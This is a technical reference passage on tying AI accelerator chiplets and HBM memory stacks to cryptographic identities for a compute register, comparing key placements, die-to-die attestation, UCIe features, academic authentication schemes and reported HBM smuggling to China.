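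Nabeel and colleagues tested this in simulation, with 64 small Arm cores on four compute chiplets, surrounded by four memory chiplets. In one test, the cores shared a calculation, and core 2 tried to overwrite the address where core 1 had stored its result. In another, a core tried to copy a secret key into shared memory. The monitor blocked both attempts.

They also produced a full layout and compared it with the same system without the security hardware:

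| Measure | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest signal delay | 9.72 ns | 9.83 ns | +1.13% |
| Power | 266.4 mW | 300.9 mW | +12.95% |
| Area of logic cells | 24.6 mm² | 26.8 mm² | +9.18% |
| Total die area | 33.6 mm² | 33.6 mm² | none |

Total area stayed the same because the chiplets on top determine the interposer's size, and the space between its wires was already empty. These figures are for 16 address rules and 16 data rules per monitor, and each doubling of the rules roughly doubled most of the overheads. A register would need only a key and a signing block, which should add less overhead than monitoring every memory request. The cores are also tiny by accelerator standards, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

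Step 2 matters most for identity because it ties the identifier to the port. If someone swaps the chiplet on port 1, the new chiplet inherits identifier 1, and nothing in the system changes. This is a sound defence against a chiplet that impersonates its neighbour, which was the threat Nabeel and colleagues had in mind. It doesn't suit a register, however, because a register must record which silicon is in each position, and the identifier names only the position. Adding a signing key to the interposer with no further check would give coverage of 0 of 4.

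The threat model has the same limit, because Nabeel and colleagues assume that trusted people assemble and run the package, and they exclude physical attacks by the end user. A register's threat model has to include both the packager and the owner as possible adversaries.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), a later survey by some of the same researchers, argues that the interposer is a better place than a separate security chiplet. The survey objects that a security chiplet can monitor only the traffic that reaches it over the network between dies, so a malicious chiplet can try to act where it won't be monitored. An interposer can monitor every message because it is the network. A security chiplet may also be compromised if an untrusted factory makes it.

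Williams and colleagues' version adds checks on the messages that keep the dies' caches consistent, which reduced a 64-core system's performance by about 4% on average. Moving the network and voltage regulators into the interposer reduced the total silicon by 18.5%, which offsets some of the expense. However, they leave secure boot to future work, and no one can rely on an identity key's responses without it.

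An interposer could help a register by detecting that a die had gone silent or moved far less data than it should, which would expose a dead substitute but not a good one. Dies are attached to this kind of interposer by microbumps, which make a weaker joint than AMD's copper bond. If someone managed to lift a die off, the interposer would still hold the key and respond to identity checks. The MI300X is already close to this design, with four AIDs in place of one active interposer and much stronger joints above them.

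### Labels and security chips on the substrate

The substrate is the easiest place to add something, because a maker can solder a small chip to it without changing the design of any die. Intel has long done this with server processors. Many Xeon packages include a Processor Information ROM, a small memory that the server's management controller can read over a slow bus. It holds data such as the part number, rated frequencies and temperature limits, and it can include a serial number. Server makers use it for inventory and to check that a processor suits the board.

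A memory of this kind is a label, because anyone who can read it can write the same contents to a blank chip. A checksum guards against read errors, but a forger can compute one too. If the maker signs the contents, a forger can't alter them but can still copy them along with the signature, because a plain memory returns the same data every time and can't sign a nonce.

A real security chip on the substrate would fix that problem but not the other. It could sign a nonce, but someone could move the interposer and all its dies to a new substrate, where they would still compute. The chip on the old substrate could still sign nonces if the maker had given it its own power and connection to the outside. Coverage is 0 of N, as with a security chip on the circuit board, though removing an interposer is much harder than unplugging a module.

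A security chip becomes useful if the other dies depend on it. *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation* (Edwards, 2021) describes a proposal by Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida in which a security module inside the package queries every chiplet at start-up, and a small block in each chiplet responds. The chiplets are also locked and don't activate until they have verified where they are running. Tehranipoor's module is a reprogrammable chip that loads its design at boot, and it may contain tamper sensors and the code that unlocks the rest of the package.

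Locking addresses the compute test, which most of the placements above do not. A compute die moved to another package would be connected to the wrong module and stay inactive. Each chiplet would also have an "odometer" that records whether it has been activated before and how long it has run. Tehranipoor intended the odometer to detect old parts resold as new, but it would also show that a supposedly new die came from a dismantled accelerator.

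Every chiplet maker has to cooperate, because every chiplet needs the extra block. NVIDIA and AMD design their own compute dies and could add the block, but they could also put the module's functions on a die they already have. A separate chip would therefore mainly make sense in a package that mixes dies from several companies. Edwards reports a seminar talk, and the proposal is not yet close to being a product.

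### A dielet meant to break

The most ambitious attempt to add an identity from outside was SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in 2014 to combat counterfeit parts. SHIELD aimed to make a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres on a side that a manufacturer could put into any component's package for less than a cent. An 800-square-millimetre compute die has 80,000 times the area of a dielet.

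The dielet was to hold a secret and have its own encryption engine and sensors that detect tampering, with no electrical connection to the component it identified. An inspector would hold a probe close to the package to power the dielet, and a server would send it a challenge and check the freshly encrypted reply. The dielet was also to be fragile enough that removing it would destroy it.

These were design goals, and the programme has since ended. No AI accelerator is known to contain a SHIELD dielet.

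The idea would suit a register badly in any case. A counterfeiter wants to move a genuine identity onto a worthless part, and a dielet that breaks on removal prevents that. Someone transplanting compute wants the identity to stay where it is, so they would leave the dielet alone and remove the silicon next to it. The dielet has no connection through which to detect this. Its sensors might give some protection by recording the heat or handling, but only if it sat close to the opened joint. Only a probe at close range can read the dielet, so every check would also need a person on site.

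### The placements compared

In the table, $N$ is the number of compute dies in the package. The second and third columns describe what happens after someone removes one compute die, or the smallest part containing it that comes away in one piece. "Computes" means the removed part could work in a new package with suitable companions and firmware. The second column assumes the remaining part can start.

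| Placement | What still answers | What still computes elsewhere | Coverage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two compute dies, no check on the other | the die with the key, if the other one left | the removed die | 1 of 2 | almost nothing if the dies are identical |
| Every compute die, all answers required | the remaining dies, one answer short | the removed die | N of N | a key and certificates for each die |
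| One key combined from all compute dies | nothing | the removed die | N of N | a more complex start-up, and one fault silences the package |
| I/O die, no check | the I/O die | the removed die, with another I/O die | 0 of N | one key block, often in cheaper silicon |
| I/O die that signs a list of compute dies | the I/O die, with a changed list | the removed die, with another I/O die | N of N | a trustworthy identifier on each compute die, and firmware to read it |
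| Every copper-bonded base die, all answers required | the remaining base dies, one answer short | the removed base die with its compute dies | 0 of N before bonding; no practical replacement afterwards | a key for each base die, and losses if one fails late |
| Active interposer, no check | the interposer | the removed die | 0 of N | transistors in a layer that usually has none |
| Security chip on the substrate, no check | the chip | the removed part, up to the whole interposer | 0 of N | one more chip in the package |
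| Security chip that unlocks the compute dies | the chip, if it tolerates a missing die | nothing, while the lock holds | N of N if the chip recognizes each die and signs the result | a lock and an identity on every compute die |
| Readable memory on the substrate | the memory or any copy of it | the removed part, up to the whole interposer | 0 of N | very little |
| SHIELD dielet | the dielet, to a probe beside it | the removed part, if the dielet survives | 0 of N | a target of under a cent, plus an inspector for every check |

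## Bind the dies so that a swap shows

A single key can give full coverage if the die that holds it checks the others, so a maker who wants few keys needs the dies to check each other every time the package starts.

### How one die proves itself to another

Call the die that answers outside verifiers A and its neighbour B. SPDM suits this check well. DMTF, the standards body that publishes SPDM, wrote it for components such as plug-in cards, but the messages work equally well between dies a millimetre apart. In outline:

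1. A boots from its own fixed code and agrees with B on a protocol version and a set of algorithms.
2. A asks for B's certificates and follows the chain up to the maker's root key. A's fuses hold a digest of that root key.
3. A sends a fresh nonce. B signs it together with a digest of the messages so far, and A checks the signature against the public key in B's certificate.
4. Each die generates a temporary key pair and sends the other the public half. Each then combines its own private half with the other's public half, and both arrive at the same session key.
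5. Under that session key, B sends the measurements of its firmware, $m_B$.
6. A compares B's public key, $pk_B$, with its record of which die belongs there. When an outside verifier later sends a nonce $n$, A signs a combined report,

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(\text{A's private key},\; n \,\|\, m_A \,\|\, H(pk_B) \,\|\, m_B),$$

where $H$ is a digest function and $m_A$ stands for A's own measurements.

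SPDM can merge the signature with the key exchange, which saves a round trip. The signature is necessary because certificates are public and anyone can copy one. The session key is necessary because something else could take over the link just after B signs, but it protects only the traffic that the two dies send under it.

A maker will probably encrypt only the management traffic between the dies, because encrypting everything on a link as fast as Blackwell's would take a lot of silicon and power. That would still let a part in B's old position forward A's challenge to B at another site. A tight limit on the reply time or a measurement of the physical joint might reveal this.

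So far, A checks B but not the reverse. For a register, having B check A may be even more useful, because it locks B to its package, as in Tehranipoor's proposal. B's fuses would hold a digest of A's key, and its boot code would stop B from working with any other die. But a fault in A would then make B useless too.

The checks would take little time. In an MI300X, the first AID would have to check three other AIDs and eight XCDs. Even at 10 milliseconds per exchange, a generous guess, the 11 exchanges would add about a tenth of a second to start-up.

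### Why the record has to list keys

A's record of its neighbours is called a manifest. It lists the public keys of the dies in one package, and the maker signs it. Say that a package leaves the factory with a die A whose key has the digest 4c1e and a die B whose key has the digest 9b07. (Real digests are much longer.) Someone later replaces B with a working die of the same model, whose key has the digest d2a5. What happens next depends on what A checks:

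| A's check on its neighbour | With the original B | With the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | starts | starts, with the same report |
| Its serial number is on a list | starts | starts, if the replacement's firmware gives the old number |
| It has a valid certificate from the maker | starts | starts, with the same report |
| Its key is in the manifest, or A stops | starts | doesn't start |
| It holds the key it presents, and A reports that key | report contains 9b07 | report contains d2a5 |

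A list of serial numbers would not reveal a swap, even if the maker signed it, because a replacement die can send any serial number. To pass the key check, the replacement would have to sign A's nonce with the private key that matches 9b07, which never left the original die.

The certificate check is the easiest to mistake for binding. It uses cryptography and keeps out counterfeits, but it does not detect this swap because the replacement die is genuine and has its own valid certificate. "Chiplet authentication" on a data sheet may mean only this check.

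The manifest also has to include A's own key. Otherwise someone could install the replacement die and give A another package's manifest, one that lists d2a5. With A's key included, the manifest can be stored in ordinary flash memory, because the maker's signature reveals any change and any other package would reject it.

It is less clear whether A should stop or report. Stopping is the stronger response, but one bad reading can then disable an expensive accelerator, and every legitimate repair needs a new manifest first. Reporting leaves the decision to the verifier, which needs the expected digest. Coverage is 2 of 2 either way. Reporting is probably better for a register whose verifiers keep an entry for each package, because it identifies the new die as well as showing that something has changed.

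### What the UCIe standard covers

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for links between dies, backed by a consortium of more than 140 companies. Its first versions mainly dealt with moving data, but the UCIe Consortium's tutorial *Software Manageability & Security* (2023) set out security requirements early on. In the tutorial, a central "anchor" die has a root of trust that handles secure boot and measures and attests the other chiplets. Every other chiplet has a smaller root of trust, called RoT-Lite, and no secret key may cross between dies unencrypted. The tutorial's goals also include management features with an extremely small footprint and protocols simple enough that not every chiplet needs a processor. These goals conflict somewhat with the security requirements, because public-key signatures are among the more demanding operations for a small chiplet.

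UCIe 2.0, released in August 2024, added a management system that spans the whole package. One element acts as the management director, which discovers and configures the chiplets and serves as the root of trust for management. *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, a white paper by the consortium's chair, Das Sharma, states that all of this is optional and that makers may add their own extensions. A product can therefore comply with UCIe 2.0 without having a management system.

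In *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery*, an article about a Siemens tool for testing UCIe designs, Negi and Dixit explain that each management element receives a unique chiplet ID during discovery. This ID is for routing messages. A replacement die would receive one just as the original did, so a register can't use it to detect a swap.

Two additions in UCIe 3.0, from August 2025, would help a maker bind dies. *UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Rea and Choudhary, 2025) describes a standard way for the director to load each chiplet's first updatable firmware. The chiplet then needs no flash of its own and waits for the director to supply the firmware, which the director could withhold if it didn't recognize the chiplet. The new version also extends the reach of the sideband, a slow auxiliary link, from 25 to 100 millimetres, so the director can connect directly to every chiplet without another die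 relaying its messages.

SPDM fits on top of this. It defines the messages, another DMTF standard called MCTP carries them, and the UCIe sideband can provide the wires. The consortium's tutorial already listed SPDM and MCTP together, and a joint plan by DMTF (2023) and the consortium scheduled the rules for running MCTP over UCIe for 2024. The sideband carries 800 megabits a second, fast enough to send a 5-kilobyte certificate chain in about 50 microseconds. But the consortium's public summaries don't list SPDM among the requirements, so running it between dies seems to be the maker's choice.

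The UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* page summarizes a later change notice that adds standard lifecycle states for chiplets, from manufacturing through field operation to end of life, and a protected module in the chiplet called the Chiplet Trust Agent. A "Security Director" can then verify that each chiplet is in the expected state, a feature called Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State. Lifecycle states could be useful to a register because a die that was already in field operation when it reached a packaging house would clearly have come from somewhere else.

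This reporting uses symmetric keys, which are cheaper than signatures. Roughly, the director and chiplet $i$ share a key $K_i$, and the chiplet returns

$$t_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(K_i,\; \text{challenge} \,\|\, \text{state}),$$

a short code that only a holder of $K_i$ can compute. An outside verifier doesn't have $K_i$ and must rely on the director to report the result honestly. If $K_i$ is unique to one die, a replacement will fail the check. If every die of a model has the same key, a replacement of that model will pass, and the summary doesn't settle which of the two applies. UCIe 4.0, released on 12 November 2026 according to TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*, includes the reporting feature and adds protection against tampering with management messages.

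None of this necessarily applies to the packages in this reference. NVIDIA and AMD use their own links to connect the dies in Blackwell and the MI300X, so each company can choose any check or none. UCIe support is therefore weak evidence that a package binds its dies, and the lack of it isn't evidence that the dies are unbound.

### One authority or several

Rambus argues that a single authority in each package should decide what counts as the right neighbour. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, the company proposes a "Main Security Chiplet" with a full root of trust that sets the rules. Every other chiplet has a lighter root of trust, which protects its identity, helps it boot securely and supplies evidence to the main chiplet. Rambus reasons that several authorities would end up with inconsistent rules, and that one strong chiplet among unprotected ones would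 invite attacks on the weakest.

This is a vendor's view, and the article ends by recommending one Rambus product line for the centre and another for the rest. Still, the design is reasonable and close to the anchor die and RoT-Lite of the UCIe tutorial. Its effect on a register would depend on the rules for accepting chiplets. Rambus describes allowing or denying chiplets by their identity, and a maker could apply that to individual dies or only to approved suppliers. If the maker checked only the supplier, a swap between two genuine dies would go undetected.

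Academic work has gone in the other direction, towards trusting each party less. Three designs come from the same researchers at the University of Central Florida and Louisiana State University. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025), in *SAFE-SiP*, consider a company that assembles chiplets from several vendors. The vendors don't want that company or its packaging house to learn the secret signatures inside their chiplets, since either could use them to pass off copies. The check works as follows:

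1. A circuit in the chiplet produces its signature.
2. The chiplet "garbles" the signature, replacing each bit with a random label. With labels of 64 bits, a 64-bit signature becomes 4,096 bits.
3. It hashes the garbled signature with SHA-256, a standard digest function, and sends out the result.
4. A chiplet that the assembling company trusts compares this with what the vendor's reference should produce.
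5. If they match, the package stores the hash in one-time memory. At later boots it disables any chiplet whose new hash differs.

Tashdid and colleagues synthesized the circuit for a 14-nanometre process and added it to five small open-source designs. The circuit made the designs 3.05% larger on average and raised their power use by 2% to 34%, with the largest increase in the design that used the least power to begin with. In their tampering tests, injected faults changed up to 49% of the output bits, which is roughly what any good hash function would produce. They didn't test a swapped chiplet or report a detection rate.

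The description of the published design also omits a step needed for the later checks to match a stored hash and still reject a recording of an earlier answer. Fresh random labels at every boot would change the hash each time, so it wouldn't match the stored value. If the labels stay fixed, the hash would match, but so would a recording.

Within months, the same team objected in *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) that SAFE-SiP relies on one integrator chiplet for the final decision, so anyone who compromises that chiplet controls every result. The same objection applies to the Rambus design and to any package in which AID 0 vouches for the rest. AuthenTree uses several integrator chiplets, which check each other and then check the remaining chiplets together. Each integrator holds only part of the secret material, and approval requires a threshold number of them. When a chiplet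 fails a check, other integrators repeat it over other routes to find out whether the chiplet or the wiring is at fault.

If there are $n$ integrators and approval takes $t$ of them, an attacker has to compromise $t$ to get a false approval. The attacker needs only $n - t + 1$ to block a true one, and ordinary faults can do the same:

| Integrators | Threshold | Needed for a false approval | Needed to block a true one |
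|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A Blackwell has two dies, so it could only do the second of these, and then one fault would stop the package. An MI300X has four AIDs and could use three of four. The benefit would be smaller if the AIDs run the same firmware, because a flaw that compromises one would compromise them all.

AuthenTree appears to add little overhead. It takes about 7,000 square micrometres per design, increasing area by 0.48% to 2.02% in the small designs tested and power by at most 1.83%. On an 800-square-millimetre compute die, the same circuit would take up less than a thousandth of a percent. But these figures are mostly for a hash circuit. Tashdid and colleagues put the delay at under a microsecond by counting the hash circuit's 96 clock cycles, and give no separate figure for the messages between integrators. The main burden of distributing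 trust is that a package needs several chiplets worth trusting, plus a way to set up and later change the shared secrets. In their test of missing contributions, leaving out any one integrator changed the final result, so the version they tested seems to need all of them.

Their third design is the most relevant to a register, because it ties each chiplet to one particular package. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026), in *InterPUF*, put the checker in the interposer. It sends signals along pairs of matching routes and records which signal arrives first. Manufacturing variation decides these races, so the results form a PUF. At enrolment the interposer hashes the stable results into a digest $R$, and each chiplet $i$ computes a commitment,

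$$G_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{ID}_i \,\|\, \text{SIG}_i \,\|\, R \,\|\, \text{tag}),$$

from its own identifier, a secret signature, the interposer's digest and an enrolment tag. At each session the interposer and the chiplet recompute $G_i$ with a cryptographic method that lets them compare results without showing each other their inputs. A replacement chiplet lacks the right identifier and signature, and the original chiplet on another interposer would meet a different $R$. Both fail.

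InterPUF's threat model is also the closest to a register's, since it includes the packaging house and people who tamper with the device in the field. It does assume an honest enrolment. The evidence comes only from simulation and circuit synthesis, and Tashdid and colleagues state that they haven't yet built a prototype. In a simulation of five chips, about 46% of the bits differed between devices, where 50% is ideal, and 98.16% agreed when they repeated a measurement. That second figure sounds better than it is. If errors were independent, a 256-bit string would come out exactly the same only

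$$0.9816^{256} \approx 0.9\%$$

of the time, and a single wrong bit changes the whole hash. The design discards unstable bits and takes majority votes for this reason, but nobody has shown on real silicon that this is enough.

Authentication also takes longer than the tens of nanoseconds given in the abstract, because the private comparison adds 5 to 30 microseconds. This delay hardly matters at start-up. A bigger obstacle is that InterPUF needs an interposer with switchable routes, which is still a research topic.

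| | SAFE-SiP | AuthenTree | InterPUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | one trusted chiplet | several integrator chiplets | the interposer |
| Added area | 1.15–7.92% | 0.48–2.02% | 0.05–0.23% for the interposer's part, 0.48–2.02% for each chiplet's |
| Added power | 2.1–34% | 0.13–1.83% | up to 0.07% for the interposer's part, 0.13–1.83% for each chiplet's |
| Time | 96–192 clock cycles | 96 clock cycles, plus messages | 5–30 microseconds |
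| Real die swapped in a test | no | no | no |

All three focus heavily on hiding chiplet secrets from other companies, which NVIDIA and AMD hardly need when they design the dies themselves. Certificates and a manifest would then give a register most of the same protection with better-tested cryptography.

### Fingerprints of the joint

A key exchange shows that a key is reachable through the link, while a physical fingerprint can show that the link itself is the one from the factory. The fingerprint also helps against answers forwarded from elsewhere. The best measurements still come from Deric and Holcomb, who timed signals between the dies of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rewire. Their FPGA has three dies on a silicon interposer.

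One die sends a known pattern to its neighbour over a wire in the interposer. The receiving die shifts its clock in steps of about 14 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and counts how often it misreads a rising signal. The shift at which it misreads half the time gives the wire's delay. Heat and clock variation affect all wires together, so Deric and Holcomb paired 288 wires into 144 cells and used only the difference in delay within each pair.

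They did this 100 times on each of 20 FPGAs, most conveniently by renting them from Amazon's cloud. To compare two measurements, they added up the changes across all cells:

$$d = \sum_{s=1}^{144} \left| D_s - D'_s \right|,$$

where $D_s$ and $D'_s$ are the readings of cell $s$ in each measurement.

| Comparison | Mean distance | Extreme value |
|---|---|---|
| Same device, measured twice | 68.3 ps | largest 124.0 ps |
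| Two different devices | 847.7 ps | smallest 686.0 ps |

The smallest distance between two devices was more than five times the largest distance between repeat measurements of the same device. Deric and Holcomb fit curves to these results and estimate error rates of around 1 in $10^{24}$. Twenty devices are too few to support an estimate that extreme, but the gap is convincing.

Heat was the main difficulty. Warming a chip by about 25 °C made repeat measurements of it differ almost as much as measurements of different devices. A simple correction for the average slowdown across all the wires removed most of this drift. Tests showed no sign of ageing, but they lasted only hours, and accelerators run for years.

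The physics should carry over to an accelerator, since Blackwell's dies also communicate through fine wiring and microbumps. Deric and Holcomb expect the method to need little adaptation for other links whose receivers can adjust their clock. But an accelerator runs hotter and its load changes faster, and only its maker can add the measuring circuit.

The experiment compared different FPGAs, which differ in both dies, the interposer and every bump. A swap leaves the original receiving die and interposer in place, so it should change the readings less. If the sending die and its joints account for a share $f$ of the variation, and the contributions are independent, the expected distance is roughly $848\sqrt{f}$ picoseconds. That is 600 for an $f$ of one half and 268 for one tenth. It would fall to 124, the distance for the worst repeat, only if $f$ were about 2%. Another of their experiments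 suggests that $f$ is well above that. Reversing the direction of the signals left the readings only weakly correlated, so the transistors at the ends seem to matter more than the wire between them. A real swap would therefore probably show, but someone should test one before a register depends on it.

The receiving die has to be trustworthy and sign the result, because a remote verifier can't measure picosecond delays over a network. The maker can take the reference measurement only after assembly, so the fingerprint identifies the finished package and can't be used to authenticate loose dies. MITRE, a US research organization that supported the work, received a patent on the idea in June 2026 (MITRE, *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects*, 2026), so a maker may need a licence.

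Delay measurements also need wires between the two dies, and dies at opposite corners of a package may have none. *ChipletQuake* (2025) proposes using a sensor on one die to check the neighbouring chiplets and the interposer by measuring impedance, a circuit's opposition to a changing current. This could complement timing, because dies in a package usually share power wiring even if they exchange no data. A changed impedance reading would be evidence of tampering but would not identify a die, so it would support a manifest of keys, not replace it.

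### Intel's precedent for approving replacements

Intel already binds several parts into one identity on a commercial scale, although the parts are whole processor packages. Its SGX technology runs programs in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't read. In a server with two or more processors, that protection has to span all of them, and a fake processor among them could expose the secrets of the rest. Intel therefore registers the set:

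1. At first start-up, the processors establish shared platform keys, and the firmware produces a platform manifest that covers every package.
2. The owner's software sends the manifest to Intel's registration service.
3. Intel checks that each package is a genuine processor, records the platform and makes its attestation certificates available.
4. If the owner replaces a package, the firmware produces a request to add the new one. Intel checks it and returns a membership certificate, which the server needs to admit the newcomer to the existing platform.

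The owner can also reset the server and register it again as a new platform with new keys. In either case, the replacement can't take on the old identity unnoticed, because Intel takes part in the process.

An accelerator maker could run the same procedure for dies. It would be simpler in one respect, because dies are replaced in the field less readily than socketed processors, so requests would be rare enough to examine one by one. But Intel checks whether the new processor is genuine, and an owner with any suitable genuine Xeon can expect approval. Whoever keeps a register of accelerators would also have to find out from its repair records what happened to the die that was removed.

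### Where binding fails

In any scheme with a manifest, whoever signs the manifest can approve a swap. In the example above, an attacker who obtained one false signature from the maker could get a manifest that pairs 4c1e with d2a5. Die A would accept the replacement, and the package would pass every check. An attacker who stole the signing key could do this for any number of packages, and wouldn't need the key if a corrupt employee could submit requests to the signing system.

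Binding also can't correct a package that was wrong from the start, such as one where a dishonest packager paired a good die A with a defective die B. The defective die may well have a working key, because most defects fall outside the small key block. It would present a valid certificate, sign the nonce and be entered in the manifest. Years later, a delay fingerprint would confirm that it is still in place. To catch this, the maker has to test that both dies compute before it signs the manifest, with its own people or equipment watching the packager.

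## Account for the memory stacks

Even if a maker binds every compute die to a key, the HBM stacks beside them remain outside the identity. This gap is older than multi-die logic. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) traces the first product with HBM to 2015, and its makers already built the stacks separately and joined them to the processor during packaging. In a register of 80-gigabyte H100s, each package has five memory stacks that the GPU's key doesn't cover. The paper puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip.

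Removing a memory stack doesn't count as a transplant here, because the stack can't compute and the key stays on the logic die with the compute circuits. It also doesn't change coverage, which counts only compute dies. But a diverted stack can be used in an unregistered accelerator.

### The identity an HBM stack carries

JEDEC, the industry body for memory chips, sets the HBM standards and published HBM3 as JESD238. Every generation up to HBM3 includes a slow serial test port that follows IEEE 1500, a general standard for testing blocks inside a chip. According to Cadence, which sells chip-design software, the port's uses include checking and repairing the bump connections and reading the temperature. HBM3 also makes its error-check results available through this port, according to Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*, so the port is useful after the stack leaves the factory.

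One of the port's instructions selects a device-identification register. Its fields include the manufacturer, the date of manufacture and a serial number. The port has separate signals for capturing and shifting data, which ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* lists, and a read goes roughly like this:

1. The GPU shifts in the code for the identification instruction.
2. The stack copies the register into a chain of storage cells.
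3. Each tick of the port's clock moves one bit out to the GPU.

HBM4 probably keeps the register, since makers still have to test and trace their stacks.

The GPU's firmware can read a memory stack's identifier across the interposer, and the memory maker's test equipment can read it through the direct-access ports on the HBM base die. *DL-PIM* (2025), a study of computing inside memory, places these ports beside the test logic. The owner's software receives only what the GPU's firmware passes on. Neither AMD's driver table of serial numbers nor the identifiers in NVIDIA's command-line tool cover the memory.

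The register holds only a label, with no key to authenticate it. The label is harder to change than a number on a lid, but a counterfeit HBM base die could return any number, and so could malicious software between the stack and the verifier.

The newer standards haven't obviously changed this. JEDEC's announcement of HBM3 is mostly about speed and the number of channels. The security feature that Tom's Hardware names for HBM4 defends against row-hammer, an attack that corrupts data by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory rows, but it doesn't identify the stack.

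### What a logic process makes possible

HBM4 doubles the number of data lines in each stack to 2,048. Tom's Hardware explains that memory makers could hardly route that many connections in a DRAM process, so they turned to logic processes, the kind foundries use for processors. According to TrendForce, SK hynix reportedly uses TSMC's 12-nanometre process for the HBM base dies it supplies to NVIDIA, and Samsung uses a 4-nanometre process. For the next version, HBM4E, TrendForce expects SK hynix to move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

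Smaller transistors leave room for the customer's own circuits, an option called custom HBM. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes what Samsung said might go there. A standard HBM base die handles only data and test paths, but a custom one could take over the GPU's memory controller, repair faulty memory cells, monitor temperature and ageing, and test itself. The base die's area depends mostly on the DRAM dies above it, and much of a standard base die is plain wiring.

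A small root of trust would presumably fit too. The stack could then sign a nonce with its own key, authenticate the GPU or be authenticated by it (over SPDM, for example), and encrypt data before storing it. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes a similar arrangement for ordinary memory modules. It puts the security logic in a buffer chip on the module, which attests to the module and sets up an authenticated channel with the processor. An HBM base die also sits between the processor and the DRAM.

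SK hynix, Samsung, Micron and TSMC do not seem to have publicly announced any of these functions in 2025 or 2026. ServeTheHome's detailed account of Samsung's talk doesn't include a root of trust, encryption or authentication. Micron will offer some customers a customized HBM4E base die made by TSMC, and Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* lists "security algorithms" as a possible use, but that is the outlet's guess. A customer could have ordered such a block privately, since these designs are rarely public.

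The lack of interest may be partly because security researchers already consider memory inside the package well protected. *BOLT* (2025), a design for private database lookups, relies on the sealed interposer to make snooping or tampering extremely difficult. This is a fair reason to leave HBM unauthenticated if the concern is stolen data, but it doesn't apply to stacks that never reach the intended package.

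Two of Samsung's plans would help a register even without a security block. The first would move the memory controller into the HBM base die, so a removed compute die would need matching custom stacks to work again, much as an XCD needs an AID. The second, which is probably years away, would stack DRAM directly on the processor with copper bonds, making the memory about as hard to remove as an XCD.

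### The trade in recovered stacks

The United States announced export controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. They cover buyers in China and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, and licence applications face a presumption of denial, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

Most of the foreign stacks known to have reached China went there as ordinary purchases. Patel and colleagues estimate the total at 13 million, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month before the controls took effect. At eight stacks each, 13 million would equip about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Grunewald and Akula arrive at the same total but attribute all of it to Samsung, so Samsung's share is less certain than the total.

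The controls left an opening for memory already packaged with a processor. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's distributor in Greater China, was supplying an older type of HBM to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese design company. Faraday had a packaging firm attach the memory loosely to a cheap logic die, then shipped the result to China, where buyers recovered the memory. By September 2025, revenue had returned to normal after Patel and colleagues exposed the flow, so they believed it had stopped. They gave no count of the recovered stacks and warned there could be other sources.

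The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* (early November 2026), summarized in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), reports that smugglers were increasingly moving memory into China attached to processors too weak for data centres. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attached the Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Workshops in China then removed the stacks, many of which cracked or warped, and threw the processors away. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E, the generation used in a B300, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship accelerator.

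Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Faraday denied breaching the rules, and its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that an HBM unit could not be recovered by desoldering (TechRadar, *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*).

The legality of the exports is also disputed. SemiAnalysis called Faraday's shipments "technically allowed". TechRadar points out that the exemption applies only where processing is the package's dominant function, which is hard to argue when nearly all of its value is in the memory. No US enforcement action over recovered HBM is publicly known. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to investigate and to warn packaging firms about suspicious orders. The Commerce Department's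 chip rule of 16 November concerned remote access, and the chairman's statement in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) doesn't mention memory. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for South Korean chipmakers* (2026) reported that Samsung and SK hynix could face tighter export checks, but because of US scrutiny of NVIDIA's shipments rather than recovered HBM.

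Two outlets described the same pattern 18 months apart, which is moderate evidence that this trade exists. The evidence on its size is weak. TechRadar notes that the November report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, seizures or failure rates.

The trade also doesn't show that anyone can take working memory out of a normal accelerator. SemiAnalysis thinks the packager made Faraday's packages easy to open, whereas the stacks in an H100 or a Blackwell sit on microbumps in hard epoxy. TechInsights did extract a Micron stack from a B300 (*High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*), but only to cut it up for analysis.

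### Whether a GPU register needs memory identity

A GPU register does not need to account for memory stacks to serve its main purpose, which is tracking where registered compute is. In the reported cases, the stacks came from ordinary sales or from decoy packages that no GPU register would have listed, so even daily memory checks on every H100 and Blackwell would have missed all of them.

Prices also make it unlikely that smugglers will strip registered accelerators for their memory. Eight stacks at $4,000 each would bring $32,000 if all of them survived removal. One package's share of a B300 server is worth about twice that at US prices, and smuggled servers cost more, so a smuggler would make far more by selling the server whole.

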